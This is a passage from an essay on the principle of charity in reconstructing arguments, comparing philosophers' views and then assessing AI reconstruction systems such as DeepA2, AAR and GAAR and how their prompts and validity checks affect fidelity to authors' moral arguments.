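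### Fairness, truth and the other person's view

Scriven defended charity partly as fairness to the writer. Govier answers that a critic has obligations to other people too. Her example is a newspaper column about the Soviet boycott of the 1984 Olympics, in which William Gold states that the nuclear weapons now in place "will not disappear". This is plausible for the next ten years, but Gold has little evidence that the weapons will never disappear. Perhaps 100,000 readers might accept the claim on the ten-year reading and come away believing the weapons will never disappear. A critic who substitutes the ten-year reading without saying so does nothing to protect them. Govier thinks a critic with a large audience of her own ought to point out the ambiguity instead.

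Lewiński doubts that arguers owe each other charity. People in a dispute test each other's claims by attacking whatever looks weakest, as chess players do, and bad claims would survive if everyone overlooked the weak points. Stevens (2021), in *Charity for Moral Reasons?*, defends the duty. On her account, someone who starts an argument presents it as a mutual exchange of reasons. If they expect the other person to work out their reasons but won't make the same effort in return, they deceive that person and treat their own reasons as more important. Stevens calls this a pro tanto duty, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it, so she could accept Govier's verdict on the column.

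Johnson and Stevens also disagree about careless arguers. Johnson would restrict charity to fully expressed arguments by serious people on serious matters, and he expects interpreters to make little effort with sloppy arguments. Stevens replies that many people argue sloppily because they can't do better, often through no fault of their own, and that they deserve as much respect as anyone else. She makes exceptions for trolls and for skilled speakers who can't be bothered. Johnson's restriction would be hard for a reconstructor to adopt anyway, because it excludes every enthymeme and therefore most of the texts people want help with.

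Stevens has the opposite worry about Govier, that moderate charity may require too little. People find flaws more easily in arguments for conclusions they reject, so a reader can, in good faith, settle on the reading that comes naturally and never notice a better one. Moderate charity doesn't help this reader, because it is a way to break ties between readings and the reader has noticed only one.

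Jonathan Adler instead justified charity by the search for truth. If the best version of an argument fails, we learn something about the whole line of reasoning, whereas refuting a clumsy version may only show that it was clumsy. Govier objects that a person evaluating an argument wants to know how well its premises support its conclusion, and the charitable reconstructor has changed the premises. And if only the truth of the conclusion mattered, there would be little point in reading the arguer closely, since one could collect relevant considerations from anywhere.

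Adler and Govier both seem right, but about different tasks. Adler's reasons apply when a niece wants to know whether she may sell the ring, and Govier's apply when someone wants to know whether the aunt argued well. Stevens notes that Evert Vedung made much the same distinction in 1983, holding that charity makes most sense for judging the merit of a position and less for judging an argument as a particular person made it. Adler also accepted a limit on his principle, because improving an argument takes effort and some arguments are too unlikely to be worth the effort.

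Govier's deepest worry about strong charity is that the interpreter's view will replace the other person's. An interpreter judges plausibility by her own standards, so the reading she finds most plausible tends to be the one closest to what she already thinks. Govier borrows an example from Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett. Hegel wrote that a moving thing is here and not here at the same moment. Someone who is sure that contradictions are never true might look for a reading without one. But in that passage Hegel was trying to say that change is paradoxical, and a reading without the contradiction would lose that point.

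Yitzhak Melamed found the same habit among historians of philosophy in a 2013 essay on interpretations of Spinoza. As Stevens summarises him, they set aside evidence that a philosopher held some view because the view is "crazy" and the philosopher a "great mind". Their readers then miss a really different way of seeing the world and what they could learn by explaining exactly why it is wrong.

Defenders of charity can answer that the stronger argument is more likely to be the one the author meant. Jacquette thinks that charity is justified only if authors are usually able to give good arguments and usually intend to. That condition may well hold for most people whose arguments we take seriously, but it doesn't help Melamed's historians much. A great philosopher probably reasoned well, but his conclusions may still sound unreasonable today, especially if he started from premises that nobody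 now holds.

An older approach ignores the argument's strength. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that a speaker who wants to show that Dorieus won a contest with a crown for its prize need only say that he won at Olympia. Everybody knows what the prize is there, so the hearers add the premise themselves. A reconstructor following this approach adds whatever premise the original audience would have supplied, whether or not it makes a good argument. This keeps the interpreter's own opinions out, but Macagno and Damele (2013), in *The Dialogical Force of Implicit Premises. Presumptions in Enthymemes*, warn that a speaker who takes a premise for granted shifts onto the hearer the burden of showing that it is unacceptable. Speakers can exploit this when the premise they need merely resembles one that people commonly accept. A reconstructor who then adds the commonly accepted premise hides the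 fact that the argument needs a different one.

### Iron men and obtuse critics

In a 2016 article, Scott Aikin and John Casey discuss the iron man, an argument that somebody has improved beyond what its author offered. "Iron man" is usually a criticism and "steelmanning" is usually praise, though both practices can produce the same list of premises. The important difference is whether readers can tell whose argument they are reading.

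An iron man can do harm even when the author likes it. Stevens points out that the author loses the chance to learn what was wrong with the original and gets credit for reasoning he didn't do. If the author doesn't like it, he has to complain about someone who was trying to be kind, which can cause more resentment than complaining about a hostile misreading.

A charitable reconstruction may harm the author's critics even more than the author. Lewiński imagines students talking about a sold-out concert. One says the weekend wasn't so bad, because "some of us" got a ticket. In strict logic "some" can mean one, so a single ticket is enough to defend the remark. In ordinary talk it suggests at least three, so a friend who takes it that way can object if fewer got in. If an analyst chooses the logical reading to be charitable to the speaker, the friend seems to have misunderstood or twisted a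 plain remark. Choosing the ordinary reading is charitable to the friend but makes the speaker's claim harder to defend. Lewiński calls this the paradox of charity, because the principle requires an analyst to be charitable to an arguer, but being charitable to one side of a dispute usually means being uncharitable to the other.

The ring example has the same problem. Suppose the niece writes back, "People sell wedding presents all the time." That is a fair counterexample to the aunt's actual words, but it looks obtuse if the reconstruction has her talking about heirlooms, because most wedding presents aren't heirlooms.

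Lewiński proposes a procedure for analysts that uses charity as a last resort. If the expression has one clear reading, the analyst takes it. Otherwise, the analyst looks for a reading that both parties agree on or, if they can't be consulted (because one of them is dead, for instance), one that is charitable to both. If these steps fail, or the parties refuse to agree, the choice depends on the setting. Lewiński gives the benefit of the doubt to the person making the claim in constructive settings, such as a classroom or a friendly conversation, and to the critic in critical settings, such as a trial or the review of an academic manuscript. In a trial, the prosecutor claims that the accused is guilty, so the judge should resolve ambiguities in the prosecutor's case in favour of the accused.

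That works well where an institution has already decided who must prove what, but much moral argument takes place in newspaper columns, sermons and family letters, where nobody has. An analyst in effect sides with the aunt by calling her letter a friendly exchange, or with the niece by calling it a quarrel over property, and so needs to defend the classification.

Arguers can also exploit the paradox. Claire Lockard's 2022 dissertation on interpretive charity in philosophy examines demands for charity made in reply to objections. If the aunt answers, "That's a very uncharitable way to take what I said," she hasn't shown what is wrong with the wedding presents. As Stevens explains Lockard's point, the objector now has to work out how the argument could survive her own criticism, and she risks seeming dim or mean if she fails. Lockard adds that people who criticise mainstream views from a minority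 position face this demand disproportionately often. Some objections do rest on misreadings, but the person who says so should be able to point to the words that the objector misread.

### Egocentric, emic and complex charity

Stevens accepts both the case for charity and the case against it. In her 2025 article she tries to reconcile them by asking to whom the argument should look strong. Egocentric charity looks for a reading that gives the interpreter a strong reason. Emic charity looks for a reading on which the argument gives a strong reason from the arguer's point of view. (Anthropologists call a description emic if it shows how a practice makes sense to the people who engage in it.)

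The aunt's letter can show the difference if it contains a little more evidence. Suppose she mentions earlier on that the family clock has stood in her hall for forty years, and that she has never thought of it as hers. An emically strengthened version, with her unstated premises in brackets, might be:

1. Your grandmother gave you the ring.
2. [The ring is a family possession, and whoever receives one looks after it for those who come later.]
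3. [One ought not to sell what one is only looking after.]
4. So you ought not to sell the ring.

Now suppose the interpreter believes that an act is wrong only if it harms somebody. His egocentric version might be:

1. Your grandmother gave you the ring.
2. [She would be hurt to learn that you had sold it.]
3. [One ought not to hurt somebody for a little money.]
4. So you ought not to sell the ring.

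The toasters are not a problem for either version, and both keep the aunt's conclusion. But if the grandmother died last year, the egocentric version fails, because there is nobody left to hurt in that way, while the aunt's reason is as good or as bad as it was before. A reader who had only the egocentric version would conclude that the death had settled the question in the niece's favour.

Stevens distinguishes a perceived reason, which a person takes to count in favour of something, from a reason that does count in favour of it. Someone who makes a promise under threat, for example, may mistakenly think that she ought to keep it. An arguer wants the interpreter to grasp her perceived reason and consider whether it is a real one. The egocentric interpreter instead searches among his own perceived reasons for one that her words could express. He will therefore miss anything she had noticed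 that he hadn't, and at worst the argument he reconstructs only repeats what he already believed.

Emic charity avoids that, but Stevens argues that it fails too, using a distinction between subjective and objective reasons. Suppose a walker has angered a poisonous snake and believes that running will save his life, when in fact this snake attacks moving targets. His belief gives him a subjective reason to run, but the facts give him an objective reason to stand still. An interpreter who uses only emic charity discovers the arguer's subjective reasons, that is, what would count in favour of the conclusion if her beliefs were true. He doesn't have to ask whether they are true. He can report accurately that the aunt regards heirlooms as things held for the family, but treat this only as a fact about her, even though she was trying to tell him something about the rings.

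Emic charity has its own version of Lewiński's paradox. An analyst who judges the whole quarrel from the aunt's outlook will find the niece's best reply, "But it's mine," barely intelligible, because on that outlook an heirloom doesn't fully belong to anyone.

Complex charity combines the two in sequence. The interpreter first works out the arguer's reason by her lights, looking for points where her view connects with his own. He then asks whether he can also recognise that reason, as he now understands it, as a reason for himself. With the ring, he may not believe that families own things across generations. But he probably does believe that people should keep to the terms on which they accept something, and that gives him a version that stays close to the aunt's thought:

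1. You accepted the ring knowing that your grandmother was passing it down through the family.
2. [One ought to keep to the terms on which one accepts something.]
3. [Selling the ring would break those terms.]
4. So you ought not to sell the ring.

Line 1 now depends on a fact he can check. Suppose the grandmother gave the niece the ring and said, "Do what you like with it." Then line 1 can't be supported this way, but the interpreter has found an objection to the aunt's actual reason. Stevens regards this as a main advantage of the method. She doesn't insist on the order, and suspects that moving back and forth may often work best.

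She then asks whether complex charity can also become toxic. It can do harm. Some far-right recruiters immerse people in their worldview until it replaces the one they had, and these recruiters want people to try to see things from the inside. A worldview may also be so degrading to the interpreter that nobody could fairly ask her to enter it. And if two people share no common ground, which Stevens thinks is rare, the emic step cannot work. She answers that in the harmful cases the method still works as intended, because it helps someone understand another person's reasons and take them seriously. Doing so is a bad idea in those cases, but for reasons that count equally against arguing in good faith with that person.

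That defence seems fair, but it depends on the emic step having succeeded. Stevens says that once the interpreter understands the arguer's reason, the egocentric step can no longer distort the argument, then corrects herself to say that he would notice if it did. An interpreter who has misread the aunt won't notice the distortion. If her remark about the clock was a joke, the version about keeping to the terms is just as invented as the version about hurt feelings, and the extra work has only made him more confident in it.

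### When the interpreter is a machine

Stevens limits her account to people who are arguing with each other. She explicitly excludes private reading of historical figures such as Hume and Kant, and arguments that an AI offers us. A program that reconstructs the aunt's letter for somebody else fits none of these cases. It is a third-party analyst, closer to Lewiński's subject than to hers, and only some of her reasoning applies to it.

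Her central moral argument mostly doesn't apply to a program summarising a letter. It concerns someone who accepts another person's effort to understand them and makes none in return. The program isn't asking the aunt to consider its own reasons, so it can't treat her unfairly in that way. The complaint about emic charity is also weaker here. Treating an arguer as an object of study is a poor way to have a conversation with her, but it is a large part of a historian's job. The complaint does apply if the user wants to know whether the aunt is right, since an accurate report of her outlook doesn't answer that.

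The objection to egocentric charity, however, is stronger when a program reconstructs the aunt's letter for a stranger. In a conversation she can say, "That isn't what I meant," but here she probably never sees the result, and the stranger may never read the letter. Lewiński's paradox also applies in full. If the program prints the heirloom version as what the aunt argued, anyone who later reads the niece's reply will take it for a straw man, even if the aunt never demanded charity.

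A language model may not have a point of view of its own from which an argument could look strong. For a model, "strong by the interpreter's lights" would mean strong according to whatever premises its training and instructions make it likely to write. The objection still applies, because those premises don't come from the author. A teacher who turns every moral argument into one about harm affects her own students, but a widely used model with the same habit would shift its users' reconstructions in the same direction, and they would have trouble noticing this by comparing their reconstructions.

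A machine can follow the sequence of complex charity, but it should keep the results of each step separate. Two people in conversation can move from "what you mean" to "what I could accept" and correct each other as they go. A reader who gets only the final list can't tell which parts came from which step. The second step should take the user's point of view, since she is deciding what to believe. The program could find out which premises she accepts before building on them.

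### Matching charity to the purpose

How far a reconstructor may strengthen an argument depends on what the reconstruction is for.

When a user wants to know whether a conclusion is true, the reconstructor can strengthen the argument freely, and can discard the author's premises altogether if better ones are available. Adler's reasoning applies to this case. According to Stevens, Paglieri also allows this kind of charity when the reader treats the arguer purely as a source of ideas. A niece deciding what to do with the ring should see the best case for selling it, along with the version about keeping to the terms and the version about hurt feelings if both are stronger than her aunt's maxim. The reconstructor must disclose that these aren't the aunt's arguments and which of her premises, if any, they retain. Otherwise the niece may think she has answered her aunt when she has answered somebody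 else. She could also easily make the reverse mistake of thinking that selling the ring is fine because the toaster counterexample refutes the maxim.

A reconstructor who attributes a view to a named author has much less freedom to strengthen the argument, and should do so only emically and only as far as the evidence about the author goes. The clock is some evidence for the heirloom version. Without it, the reconstructor should keep the flawed maxim, and can note that a premise about heirlooms would avoid the problem. The reconstruction of the Calgary letter should keep the hasty inference for the same reason. Plausibility can decide between readings that fit equally well, as Govier proposes, provided that the reconstructor tells the reader about the tie. The reconstructor should also give evidence that the author held each added premise. A judgment that a sensible person would have meant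 it is rather weak evidence, particularly if the author lived in another century or a language model is making the judgment.

In teaching, how much an argument is strengthened matters less than whether students can see the changes. A teacher demonstrating how to improve an argument can depart far from the original if it stays on the board beside the new version, with a reason for each change. In feedback on a student's own essay, it is better to strengthen the argument only as far as the student can recognise the thought as her own, and to point out which premise she still has to write down and defend. Lewiński counts the classroom as a setting where students should get the benefit of the doubt, but if a program turns a weak paragraph into a strong argument and praises the student for it, she never learns that the paragraph was weak.

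A referee has the least room to strengthen an argument, because any strengthening on one side counts against the other. She can safely make the repairs that both parties accept. Beyond that, she should follow the burden of proof where the setting has one, and say so and whom it favours. Where it has none, she can judge the exchange on each reading. Lewiński considers this approach illuminating but worries that it would stretch an analyst's resources and multiply alternative histories of the same discussion. A program can easily produce a second analysis, so only the multiple histories remain a serious worry, and they are manageable when the dispute depends on a single phrase. In the dispute over the ring, the referee could report that the niece's reply succeeds against what her aunt wrote but fails if her aunt meant heirlooms, and cite the remark about the clock as evidence that she did.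 The referee shouldn't accuse the niece of attacking a straw man, because her aunt did write "you don't sell presents".

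## How current systems make these choices

People who build a reconstruction system have to decide how far it may strengthen an argument before they know whose argument it will be or what the reader wants it for. They rarely state this decision as a rule about charity. More often they make it through their choice of training examples, a line in a prompt, or the test a draft must pass before the program prints it. Three systems published between 2021 and 2026 are good examples because each borrows from the one before. Gregor Betz is an author of all three papers.

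### Training a model to find valid arguments

Betz and Richardson produced the training data for DeepA2, the earliest of the three, by working backwards from arguments to texts. A program assembled a valid argument from a stock of inference patterns, then wrote a text that presented it more or less imperfectly, leaving out premises, adding irrelevant sentences or obscuring the logical form. The model (a version of T5 with 770 million parameters, small by present standards) learned to reconstruct the argument from the text. Every training text was based on a valid argument, so the model will try to make a valid argument out of any input, however fallacious. Betz and Richardson describe it as "maximally charitable".

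The system was tested on synthetic texts about other subjects, using sixteen procedures. The simplest reconstructs the argument directly from the text. Another drafts a reconstruction, rereads the text using the draft to pick out the author's reasons, and then reconstructs the argument again from those reasons. Each of the three main procedures produced a valid argument for a little over 70% of the texts, but for nearly every text at least one of the sixteen did. Because a theorem prover can check validity automatically, a program can run all sixteen and keep the valid arguments.

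Keeping every reconstruction that a theorem prover finds valid is itself a charitable policy, and it doesn't check whether the reconstruction is faithful to the text. Among the reconstructions whose conclusion differed in wording from the one the text was built to present, 68% were still valid. Betz and Richardson take this as evidence that the model can handle underdetermination. Some of those conclusions may be paraphrases or defensible alternatives, but others could be misreadings, and a theorem prover can't distinguish these cases.

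A model that repairs every argument seems useless for finding fallacies, so Betz and Richardson looked at how much the repairs differed. Suppose someone argues: "If Tom stole the bicycle, he would avoid the police. He does avoid the police. So he stole it." This is invalid because Tom may be avoiding the police for another reason, such as an unpaid parking fine. A reconstructor can make it valid by reversing the first premise (if he avoids the police, he stole the bicycle), by ruling out every other reason for avoiding them, or by drawing a different conclusion. A valid text needs no such repair, so independent reconstructions of it should be similar.

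To test the idea, they ran thirteen reconstruction procedures on a dataset in which the conclusion followed from the premises in a third of the texts, contradicted them in a third and was independent of them in the rest. Reconstructions of the same text tended to agree when the original was valid and to disagree when it wasn't. But classifiers that used this agreement, along with other features of the reconstructions, beat the random baseline by only 10%, far behind models built for that dataset. The texts also stated all their premises. Reconstructions of an ordinary enthymeme could differ simply because there are several good ways to complete it.

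### Adding premises until the proof works

Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, built their reconstruction engine, AAR, to check peer reviews at AI conferences. When a reviewer criticises a paper, the engine writes out the criticism as premises and a conclusion, so that somebody can compare each premise with the paper. It works in a loop:

1. A language model picks out the reviewer's conclusion and reasons word for word.
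2. It drafts a full list of premises and a conclusion, and translates them into formulas of first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for words such as "all", "and" and "if".
3. A solver, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, searches for a way to make all the premises true and the conclusion false. If there is none, the argument is valid.
4. The language model translates the formulas back into English, which tends to make the logical connections plainer than in the draft.
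5. A judging model compares the result with the original criticism and either accepts it or explains what is wrong.

A failure at step 3 or step 5 sends the engine back to step 2 with feedback, up to ten times.

With Claude Sonnet 3.7 handling the language, the share of valid reconstructions rose from 89.5% without feedback to 100% with it, and human raters' fidelity scores rose from 2.91 to 4.47 out of 5. The feedback loop took about three rounds on average. So for this kind of text, a system can improve validity and fidelity together.

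In one case, a reviewer remarked that the researchers could have tried a cheaper method and that the results would be interesting to see. Without feedback, the model concluded that the researchers *should* have tried it, and supplied the premise that if they could have done something interesting, they should have done it. This argument is valid but rather unfair to the reviewer. With feedback, the model concluded only that the cheaper method would have been interesting to evaluate.

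AAR sets its policy on charity in three prompts. The drafting prompt requires a deductively valid argument and permits implicit premises where needed. The judging prompt includes an instruction to "prefer the strongest sensible reading" of ambiguous passages. This instruction appears under the heading "Accuracy & Charity", as though the two could not conflict, so the judging model has no clear basis for rejecting a sensible reading that is stronger than the reviewer's own.

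The third prompt, used just before the solver runs, has the model add any formulas the proof needs and remove any it doesn't. The solver therefore tests premises that the model has already had a chance to fix, which makes a perfect validity score less impressive than it sounds.

Premises added to repair an argument can hurt the person they are meant to help. Under one of the scoring methods in *ReviewScore*, a criticism counts as misinformed if any of its premises is false, including an implicit one. If the engine supplies a false premise, a reviewer can get a bad mark for something she never wrote. Ryu and colleagues reduced this risk by having annotators skip any reconstruction they rated below 4 for fidelity. Their other scoring method gives no weight to trivially true premises, which they note are often conditionals included only to make the inference valid.

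### Leaving the author's mistakes in

AAR did worse outside peer reviews, which contain many deductive arguments. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) report that AAR distorted arguments about politics, society and law, typically by turning inductive arguments into deductive ones. Their engine, GAAR, keeps AAR's loop and adds four things to it.

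A language model now checks the argument for fallacies before reconstruction begins. If it finds a formal fallacy (a mistake in the argument's form, like the one about Tom), the engine leaves the argument invalid and skips the solver's test. An argument with an informal fallacy, such as a generalisation from one case, still gets a valid reconstruction. The drafting prompt also describes four kinds of argument: deduction, induction, analogy and abduction (inference to the best explanation). In another version, it describes sixty of Walton's argumentation schemes. After checking validity, the solver deletes premises that no proof of the conclusion uses. The judging model tests separately for accuracy (nothing distorted), completeness (nothing essential missing) and parsimony (nothing unnecessary).

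Ryu and colleagues follow one short argument through all the stages. Its author says that we allow contraception, that abortion is "in effect, no different" because it also prevents the development of a potential human being, and that the analogy is even closer for the morning-after pill. The author concludes that if we allow these measures, we should allow abortion.

The first draft relied on a general rule that if two practices both prevent the development of a potential human being, and we allow one, then we should allow the other. The solver found the argument valid and deleted the mention of the morning-after pill, which the proof didn't need. The judging model then rejected the rule as too general, because it would also cover abstinence, which the author clearly didn't intend. The second draft passed after replacing the rule with the narrower premise that if contraception and abortion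 are relevantly similar in that respect, and we allow contraception, then we should allow abortion.

The new premise is close to the author's last sentence, so it can reasonably be called accurate. But the test labelled "accuracy" also made the argument harder to refute, because the narrower premise avoids the critic's easiest objection to the general rule. Secretly putting a contraceptive in a woman's coffee also prevents the development of a potential human being, and nobody thinks we should allow that because we allow contraception. This is a counterexample to the general rule but not to the narrower premise. The author may have relied on the general rule, however. "No different" suggests that the shared feature is what matters morally, and a reader who takes the remark that way will think the final version is too generous to the author.

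### How often the judge preferred each system

Ryu and colleagues compared GAAR with other methods by having a language model choose the more faithful of two reconstructions of the same text, or call a tie. The last column below gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against GAAR, excluding ties, so 50% would mean an even match. The methods in the first six rows use a single prompt with no loop.

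| Method | Valid (%) | Preferred to GAAR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 39.2 | 32.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | 59.2 | 44.6 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 51.7 | 46.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 60.8 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| AAR | 100.0 | 21.4 |
| GAAR with sixty schemes | 100.0 | 46.5 |
| GAAR with four kinds of argument | 100.0 | (baseline) |

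AAR has a perfect validity score but the worst result for fidelity, so a high validity score alone is not a reason to trust a reconstruction. But the models with the lowest validity also did badly on fidelity, and GAAR matches or beats every other system on both measures, so the table doesn't show a simple trade-off between the two.

Most of GAAR's advantage over AAR seems to come from the judging stage. When Ryu and colleagues removed the feedback on fidelity, the engine's reconstructions stayed 100% valid but won only 25.3% of decided comparisons with the full version. When one coarse test replaced the three, the reconstructions won 38.2%. Dropping one of the three tests made much less difference, with win rates of 45.9% to 48.6%.

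The prompt for these comparisons differs from the one inside the loop. It tells the model not to reward a reconstruction for improving the author's logic, and to count premises that repair a gap in the original as unnecessary. Bridging premises are acceptable only if they make explicit what is clearly implicit. Inside the loop, the judging prompt still contains AAR's instruction to prefer the strongest sensible reading. GAAR's drafts therefore first have to satisfy a charitable judge and then compete before one instructed not to be charitable. Both judges are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and differ only in their instructions, so assessing how charitable a system is requires reading its prompts as well as knowing which model it uses.

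The win rates are also relative, so a method can win every comparison with reconstructions that the original writers would reject, as long as its rivals' are worse. Ryu and colleagues leave out ties and don't say how many there were. The validity percentages are consistent with a sample of 120 texts. Even if the judge had decided all 120 comparisons, the margin of error on GPT-5.2's 48.8% would be about nine percentage points either way, so that result is best treated as a draw. AAR's 21.4% is far too low to be explained by chance.

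Claude Sonnet 4.5 both writes GAAR's reconstructions and judges them, so it might favour its own phrasing. That can't explain AAR's poor result, because AAR ran on the same model, but it could have lowered GPT-5.2's score by a few points. A human expert checked a sample of the judge's decisions and found 89.5% of them correct. This is only partly reassuring, because the expert could see the judge's decisions, which makes agreement easier than in a blind comparison. The sample also included no pairs with GPT-5.2.

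The validity column needs care too. For the single-prompt methods, Ryu and colleagues had a model formalise each reconstruction exactly as written, with orders not to add or change a premise. The engines' loop still contains the step that adds missing formulas before the solver runs. And the single prompt never says that the argument has to be valid. It gives templates for each kind of argument and asks for implicit premises "if needed", so GPT-5.2's 80.8% shows what it tends to write with those templates and not the best it can do. (GAAR's own 100% presumably leaves out formal fallacies, which the engine keeps invalid on purpose, but the paper doesn't explain this.)

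### Which models the tests covered

Ryu and colleagues ran GAAR on thirteen model configurations: GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with little and with much reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at two settings each, and Grok 4. GPT-5.2 at its highest setting gave the most faithful reconstructions. It scored 1131 on their rating scale against 976 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gap that corresponds to winning about 71% of decided comparisons. They chose Claude because it cost less than a quarter as much. The near-draw in the table is therefore between a stronger model without the engine and a weaker model with it, so it does not show that the engine adds nothing.

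All of these models are from 2025. Extra reasoning raised GPT-5.2's validity from 51.7% to 80.8% but hardly changed Claude's, so it is hard to predict how later models would score. The single-prompt figures will probably become outdated first. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu and colleagues had already found that AAR's output improved considerably when they replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.

### Turning weak inferences into premises

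GAAR has to produce valid reconstructions even of arguments that were not meant to be deductive, so it adds the associated conditional, as in the argument about roses and violets. Its templates for induction, analogy and abduction all end with such a conditional.

As a result, good and bad inductive arguments look the same. "My neighbour's dog bit me, so all dogs are vicious" becomes valid with the added premise "If my neighbour's dog bit me, all dogs are vicious." An argument based on a careful survey of ten thousand dogs would get a premise of the same form. The difference in quality between the two arguments now depends on how plausible each conditional is, which the reader has to judge without help from the form.

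Writing an argument's inference as an explicit conditional premise sometimes makes its weakness easier to notice. Ryu and colleagues give the example of a text against compulsory vaccination into which a model had inserted an appeal to authority. GAAR's reconstruction includes the premise that if Dr. Fauci states that a free society can't force people into medical procedures, then mandatory vaccination policies should be rejected. Few people would accept that premise once they saw it written down.

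This approach works less well when the author relied on a principle. In another text in the dataset, from a debating handbook, the author claims that vivisection exploits and tortures innocent animals to benefit humans, and that this is "wrong on principle". The reconstruction replaces the principle with a long conditional, which says that if vivisection involves exploiting and torturing animals, if animals are innocent, and if advanced mammals feel pain and fear as we do and are used in vivisection, then vivisection is morally wrong. A critic of the original could ask whether the principle also condemns factory farming and, if so, whether the author accepts that, but these questions don't apply to the reconstruction because it is only about vivisection. The judging prompt includes a long warning against universal claims that go further than the author intended, but none against losing general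 claims that the author did make.

These conditionals also help explain why so much of the output is absent from the source texts. Ryu and colleagues ran GAAR on 3,175 texts to create the Arguinas dataset. The average reconstruction has about eight premises, and about 41% of all premises are implicit. The share is 52% for short texts from a recent edition of a debating handbook. People wrote 42.8% of the source texts, and the rest are by language models, which leave less unstated.

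A system can avoid the problem by representing the inference separately from the premises. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns a text into a diagram of statements joined by arrows for support and attack. An objection can target either a statement or an arrow. If someone argues that it rained because the lawn is wet, a critic who replies "the sprinkler ran overnight" is attacking the arrow, because the critic accepts that the lawn is wet but denies that this shows it rained. The diagram can represent this objection without the added premise "if the lawn is wet, it rained."

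The pipeline includes no solver. After the model has worked out which statements support which, an optional step has it generate "plausible" implicit premises for each arrow in the diagram. Without this step, the diagram contains more or less only what the author said. Pirozelli and colleagues warn that some of the generated premises will be trivial and need filtering.

The optional step can also blur the moral distinction between pressure and duty. In one example, a text predicts that a teacher "will have to approve all students" because the college doesn't want to lose tuition fees. The diagram's conclusion is that the teacher "must approve all students", and an added premise describes the teacher as "obliged or compelled" to follow the board. The author was describing pressure, but a reader of the diagram could easily think the argument was about duty.

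### Looking for fallacies first

GAAR checks for fallacies before reconstructing an argument because arguments with formal fallacies need a different kind of reconstruction. But whether a text contains a fallacy often depends on how one interprets it, and the engine runs the check before it has produced an interpretation.

One published example is an argument that there are no objective moral absolutes. Its premises are that if there were none, we would expect cultures and eras to differ widely over matters such as just war and punishment, and that they do differ widely. As a deduction, this has the same flaw as the argument about Tom, and GAAR leaves it invalid. But the passage can also be read as an inference to the best explanation, one of the four kinds of argument that GAAR's drafting prompt describes. The words "we would expect" suggest this reading, as does the claim in the last sentence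 that a rival view "fits the evidence better". On this reading there is no formal fallacy, and a critic would need to show that another explanation of the differences, perhaps that moral truths exist and are hard to discover, is at least as good.

GPT-5.2 deliberately put the fallacy in this text, so the engine's verdict matches the label. But a person who wrote the same words might well have meant the explanatory argument, and could reasonably object to the reconstruction.

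For the argument about contraception and abortion, the check returned "false equivalence". People on either side of that debate disagree about whether the two are equivalent in the way that matters, so the verdict amounts to one side's answer. The drafting model had this verdict available when it wrote the premises, but the finished list doesn't mention it.

GAAR has a safeguard against wrong verdicts. Ryu and colleagues reason that if a verdict is wrong, no draft will satisfy the later stages, so the engine can revise the verdict after a set number of rounds. This should catch some mistakes, but it is less likely to catch a false report of a formal fallacy, because such a report switches off the solver's test and the judging model is prompted to disregard validity, "especially if the argument is formally fallacious". Only the judging model's sense of what the author meant can then stop an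 invalid reconstruction of a good argument. With informal fallacies, a valid draft may pass whether or not the verdict was right.

The fallacy steps helped on the texts that Ryu and colleagues tried. The engine with those steps won 73.6% of decided comparisons against the engine without them on texts with formal fallacies, 67.1% on texts with informal ones and 56.3% on the rest. GPT-5.2 inserted a fallacy of a specified type into each of the dataset's deliberately fallacious texts, and these fallacies are probably clearer than the ones people write by accident. The comparison prompt also favours any method that leaves mistakes in place. These results support keeping the steps, but they don't show how often the check would misclassify a sound but loosely worded human argument as fallacious.

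### Training only on arguments that work

Ryu and colleagues also used GAAR's output to train smaller models, expecting that learning to reconstruct arguments would make the models better at evaluating them. It generally did. Two versions of Qwen3 trained on Arguinas and then on a particular task got the best score on six of seven tasks and the second best on the other, compared with versions trained on the task alone or on other material first. On Habernal and colleagues' test of choosing the right missing premise, the smaller version's score rose from 86.5% to 90.8%. Some other gains were slight, such as the larger version's rise from 84.5% to 85.4% on a test of logical reasoning.

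The researchers left the deliberately fallacious texts out of this training because including them lowered the scores, which they attribute to the tests containing mostly fallacy-free arguments. The decision is reasonable for doing well on those tests, but it also brings back DeepA2's policy. The trained models learn almost entirely from texts that are reconstructed as valid arguments, so they have little chance to learn when to leave an argument invalid. A student who gave such a model a fallacious essay would most likely get back a valid argument, with no hint that her own was invalid.

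The same training seems to make small models less faithful to the text. The trained version of Qwen3-8B wrote valid reconstructions for 95.0% of texts, compared with 25.8% for the ordinary chat version of the same model with its thinking mode off. Yet the judge preferred the ordinary version in 64.0% of decided comparisons. The judge was instructed to penalise repairs, which probably explains part of that lead. But this can't explain all of the trained model's weakness, because GAAR's own reconstructions are also valid and full of added premises, and they beat the trained model in 60.5% of decided comparisons. The small model apparently learned to write arguments with the right form more easily than it learned to fit them to the text.

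## Filling gaps without adding the machine's own moral premises

When a reconstructor fills a gap in an argument about who stole a bicycle, the added premise is usually factual. In a moral argument, the added premise is often a moral principle, and readers who see it listed with the other premises will naturally assume it is the author's.

Moral texts are especially vulnerable to this because so many of them give facts and then a verdict. David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that moralists pass from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. To make such an argument valid, the reconstructor has to add a moral bridging premise, which links the factual claims to a conclusion about what is right, wrong or ought to be done. The facts seldom determine which premise to add. Two neighbours can agree about everything that happens in a chicken shed and still disagree about whether to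 close it, or agree to close it for different reasons.

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), which evaluates language models as moral assistants, describes the step from an abstract value, such as loyalty, to a specific precept as abduction. The reasoner already has one statement and looks for another that would imply it. A reconstructor does much the same when it looks for a principle that would imply a given verdict, and it can usually find several that would.

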